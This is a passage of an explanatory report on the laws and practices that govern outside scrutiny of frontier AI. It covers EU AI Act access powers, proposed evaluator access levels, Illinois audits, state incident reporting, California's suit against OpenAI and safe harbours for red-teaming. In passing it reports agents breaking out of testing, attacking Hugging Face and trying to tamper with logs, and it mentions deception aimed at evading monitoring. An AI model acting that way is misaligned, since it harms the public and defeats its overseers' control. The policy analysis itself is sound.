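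The movement's writings don't directly answer the objection that publishing classifiers helps people evade them. The closest they come is a statement about licences that forbid harmful uses. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree* reports that in April 2026 the foundation argued that such licences take away users' freedom without giving them anything they need to control their own computing. A company that released its classifier under a free licence therefore couldn't forbid attackers to practise on it, though a ban would do little to stop them. The Open Source Initiative treats safety as a separate question, partly for governments to settle. For classifiers that screen requests for help with weapons, the practical compromise so far has been to give vetted testers such as UK AISI deep access on condition of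 secrecy. Stallman's rule against promising secrecy would exclude any tester who had to make that promise to get a copy of the software.

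## What the law lets outsiders see

Stallman's principles support a user's claim to a copy of a program, but lawmakers have mostly given outsiders narrower access. Under the AI laws of the European Union and three American states, officials or auditors may see some of a developer's records, and everyone else sees only what the developer publishes.

The American laws place their heaviest duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The table gives the main provisions as of December 2026.

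| Law | Who may look, and at what | From when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission and experts it appoints: documents, the model, source code | 2 August 2026 | Nothing automatically |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities: automatic logs | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Nothing from the logs |
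| California SB 53 | The state's emergency office: incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | 1 January 2026 | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model |
| New York RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services: much the same as in California | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | State agencies: much the same as in New York. An independent auditor: all materials the audit reasonably needs | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Reports on new models; from 2028, the framework and a redacted audit report |

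### The European Commission's powers

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from companies that make general-purpose models, such as GPT or Claude. If the documents don't settle whether a company has complied, or the Commission needs to investigate a large-scale risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. The Commission may appoint independent experts and require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

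This is the strongest power in the table. The Commission's experts could send a model the 1,000 harmful requests from the first section and count the refusals, instead of relying on the developer's account of its own test. But only the Commission can start an evaluation, so a university researcher who doubts a safety claim can send it evidence and hope that it acts. Officials and their experts must also protect trade secrets and source code, and the Act does not oblige the Commission to publish its findings.

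### What "appropriate" access could mean

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't list what each involves.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose an access level for each of the three meanings. Each level includes everything in the one before.

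| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the company tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Query it, read its reasoning, switch filters off, try versions without safety training | System prompt, risky topics in the training data, how well the filters perform | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, state of the art | See token probabilities and classifier responses; train it further on their own data | Sampling settings and how the company ran its own tests | A significant jump in ability |
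| AL3, more innovative | Examine all its internal activity; test the classifiers separately | Full internal reports and transcripts, contents of the datasets, filter thresholds | A release decision that depends on the result |

Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and more at the third. The 20-day figure comes from the Code, which treats it as appropriate for most evaluations. Companies have often given evaluators much less time. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

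Even with AL1 access, an evaluator could switch the filters off and find out how many of the 980 refusals came from the model itself, which RefusalBench could not show. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2, and UK AISI has had parts of it, such as classifier scores. In January they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. OpenAI's November agreement with Goodfire, which covers models' internal activity, may change that.

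The researchers matched the levels to the Code using their own reading of it, and they acknowledge that others could read it differently. The Code's wording also has a weakness, because if "best practice" means what companies already do, they can keep the minimum low by all offering little. The figure of 20 days is more useful because it does not depend on what companies already do.

Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access helps evaluators find dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts miss, and that evaluators with time to repeat a test are less likely to overstate a danger. They also list several risks to the company. An evaluator could work out parts of a model's design from its token probabilities. Someone who tests several companies' models might unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another, and a leaked list of successful attacks would help criminals.

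They think existing precautions can handle most of this. Evaluators can work through an API, so the weights never leave the company's servers, and companies can use temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised rooms. But these precautions take staff time, and a long test can delay a release. If the company keeps training the model during those 20 days, the evaluators may test a model quite different from the one it releases.

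To rerun an evaluation months later, outsiders would need access to the same version of the model, even after newer versions have replaced it. Charnock and colleagues say independent replication depends on such lasting access, but none of their three levels includes it.

### Which logs the AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. The supplier must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and hand them over if a national authority requests them and gives reasons.

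These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law passed that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act's record-keeping rules would not cover most of the records that investigators needed in 2026. The rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, and not to an agent taking a cybersecurity test inside a laboratory. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market. If agents had broken out of a European laboratory during such a test, Article 12 would not have required the laboratory to log what they did. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short when faults come to light slowly. Cloudflare learned of the unauthorised certificates for its address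 about a year and a half after the first one was issued.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law's annual independent audit as a first, with no equivalent in California or New York law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes this an audit of compliance. A developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident. The auditor judges whether the developer has followed the framework and assesses its internal controls. If a developer promised in its framework to test for hacking skills before each release, the auditor would check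 that the test took place. The developer could pass the audit with a weak test if its framework didn't commit it to a stronger one.

The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, without redactions. But to protect trade secrets or security, the developer may forbid the auditor to take notes, make copies or remove anything. An auditor who wanted to regrade the 1,000 transcripts behind the 98% figure would have to read them on the company's premises and, under the strictest rules, could not write down its grades. The auditor could object that it reasonably needs notes, and the Act does not make clear which provision would prevail.

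Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security and secrecy allow. State officials can ask for access to the report, but what they see may also be redacted. The report must explain the auditor's methods and what kind of information the auditor reviewed, so readers should at least learn whether the auditor saw test records or only policy documents.

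The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", but a joint business like the one between Anthropic and Accenture looks like the kind of tie the Act is meant to exclude.

Opponents of the bill focused on the audits. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes Ninia Linero of TechNet, an industry group, who said private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms can already do the work. His reply doesn't fully address her objection. The Act refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but OpenAI says the industry has none for embedded assessments, and two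 competent auditors could judge the same controls differently.

 

Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement". The $500 million revenue threshold exempts almost all such companies. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, by contrast, argued that transparency, testing and auditing are a foundation and that the law should demand more.

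A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue, so a researcher who spots a violation has to persuade that office to act.

### Reports without an audit in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to the Californian law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

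The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results with each new model. The developer must also state how far outside evaluators took part, but if none did, it can comply by saying so. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, to help people verify claims about models. That makes a figure such as 98% easier to collect and compare, but someone checking it would still lack the prompts, the grader and the transcripts.

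Developers also have to report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. The public gets an annual summary of these reports without company names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. People can't obtain the reports themselves through freedom-of-information requests.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to tamper with logs, so their attack might qualify on that basis, but a company's lawyers could reasonably argue that it doesn't.

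Employees are another source of information. The Illinois General Assembly protected safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but not those who report to outside assessors. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his contact with METR. An employee in his position could not rely on this protection for what they told METR.

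Two Californian bills from 2025 dealt with AI certifiers and auditors, but neither would have given outside researchers a right to see a developer's records. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them.

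The White House Accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so outsiders have no remedy under it if a company turns them away.

### Checking the 98% claim under these laws

Most of these laws let somebody inspect something. Very few would let anyone copy the test or run it again.

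| Who wants to check | Inspect | Copy | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The European Commission's experts | Yes, including source code | Not guaranteed | Yes, on the model the Commission gets access to |
| An auditor in Illinois | Yes, as far as the audit needs it | Not if the developer forbids it | No right to |
| State agencies | Incident reports, summaries and the redacted audit report | Only of what they receive | No right to |
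| A researcher or journalist | Only what the company publishes | No | Only as a customer, on today's service |

The state laws could help indirectly because they prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If the 1,000 requests concerned biological weapons and the true refusal rate was 70%, publishing a rate of 98% could be a violation, and the attorney general would have a reason to look at the records. The developer would have a defence if its mistake was honest and reasonable.

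### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office claims the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

California's two main claims against OpenAI do not rely on SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that one claim alleges unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety, and the other alleges that the company's testing is a public nuisance. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, any profits from that conduct, and $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalty would be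 only $200,000 per defendant, so the court orders would probably matter more.

AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks, and the state has not proved its allegations in court.

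The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint's statement that the full extent of the violations is unknown "due to OpenAI's lack of transparency". OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

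Both points have some merit. The public knows more about OpenAI's July incident than about most companies' failures, partly because OpenAI let investigators in. The state is now using the company's disclosures against it, and other companies' lawyers may conclude that publishing less is safer. That is an argument for making disclosure compulsory, since a company would then gain less by staying silent.

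A lawsuit can force a company to hand over logs. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant records from the other, and a judge can order a party to comply. In the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. An earlier order in the same case had made OpenAI keep conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

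California could seek the July run records in the same way, and it had already served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. It could also ask Hugging Face for its server records and compare the two sets. But such records usually go to lawyers and their experts, who are under orders to keep them confidential. The public sees only what the parties file openly or present at trial, and they could settle before doing either.

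### Researchers with no contract

Academics and journalists usually test hosted models as ordinary customers. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards or ask for dangerous material, so sending 1,000 harmful requests could break the terms even if they are meant to check a safety claim. The company could then suspend the account, ending the study early. OpenAI switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts while UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards, but doctoral students don't get that exemption.

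Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. Because a company can't easily tell researchers from attackers by their prompts, the proposal would either let independent bodies such as universities vet researchers or give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

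A company that never intended to sue researchers can easily promise not to. Protecting their accounts from suspension is harder, because an attacker could pose as a researcher. Vetting reduces that risk, but it favours people at well-known institutions over independent researchers and journalists.

In 2024, researchers asked for an exemption from the US federal ban on breaking digital locks so that they could test AI systems for bias and other faults. The Copyright Office recommended against it, partly because the obstacles they described came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from the ban.

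Some developers offer outside researchers partial protection. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. The EU Code goes further. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who study their models after release. The evaluators must not misuse user data, disrupt the service or endanger public safety, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

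That promise covers account suspensions as well as lawsuits, and it comes with free access to the model. But companies choose the evaluators from applicants, using their own published criteria. A journalist who tests the model through an ordinary subscription still depends on the terms of service.
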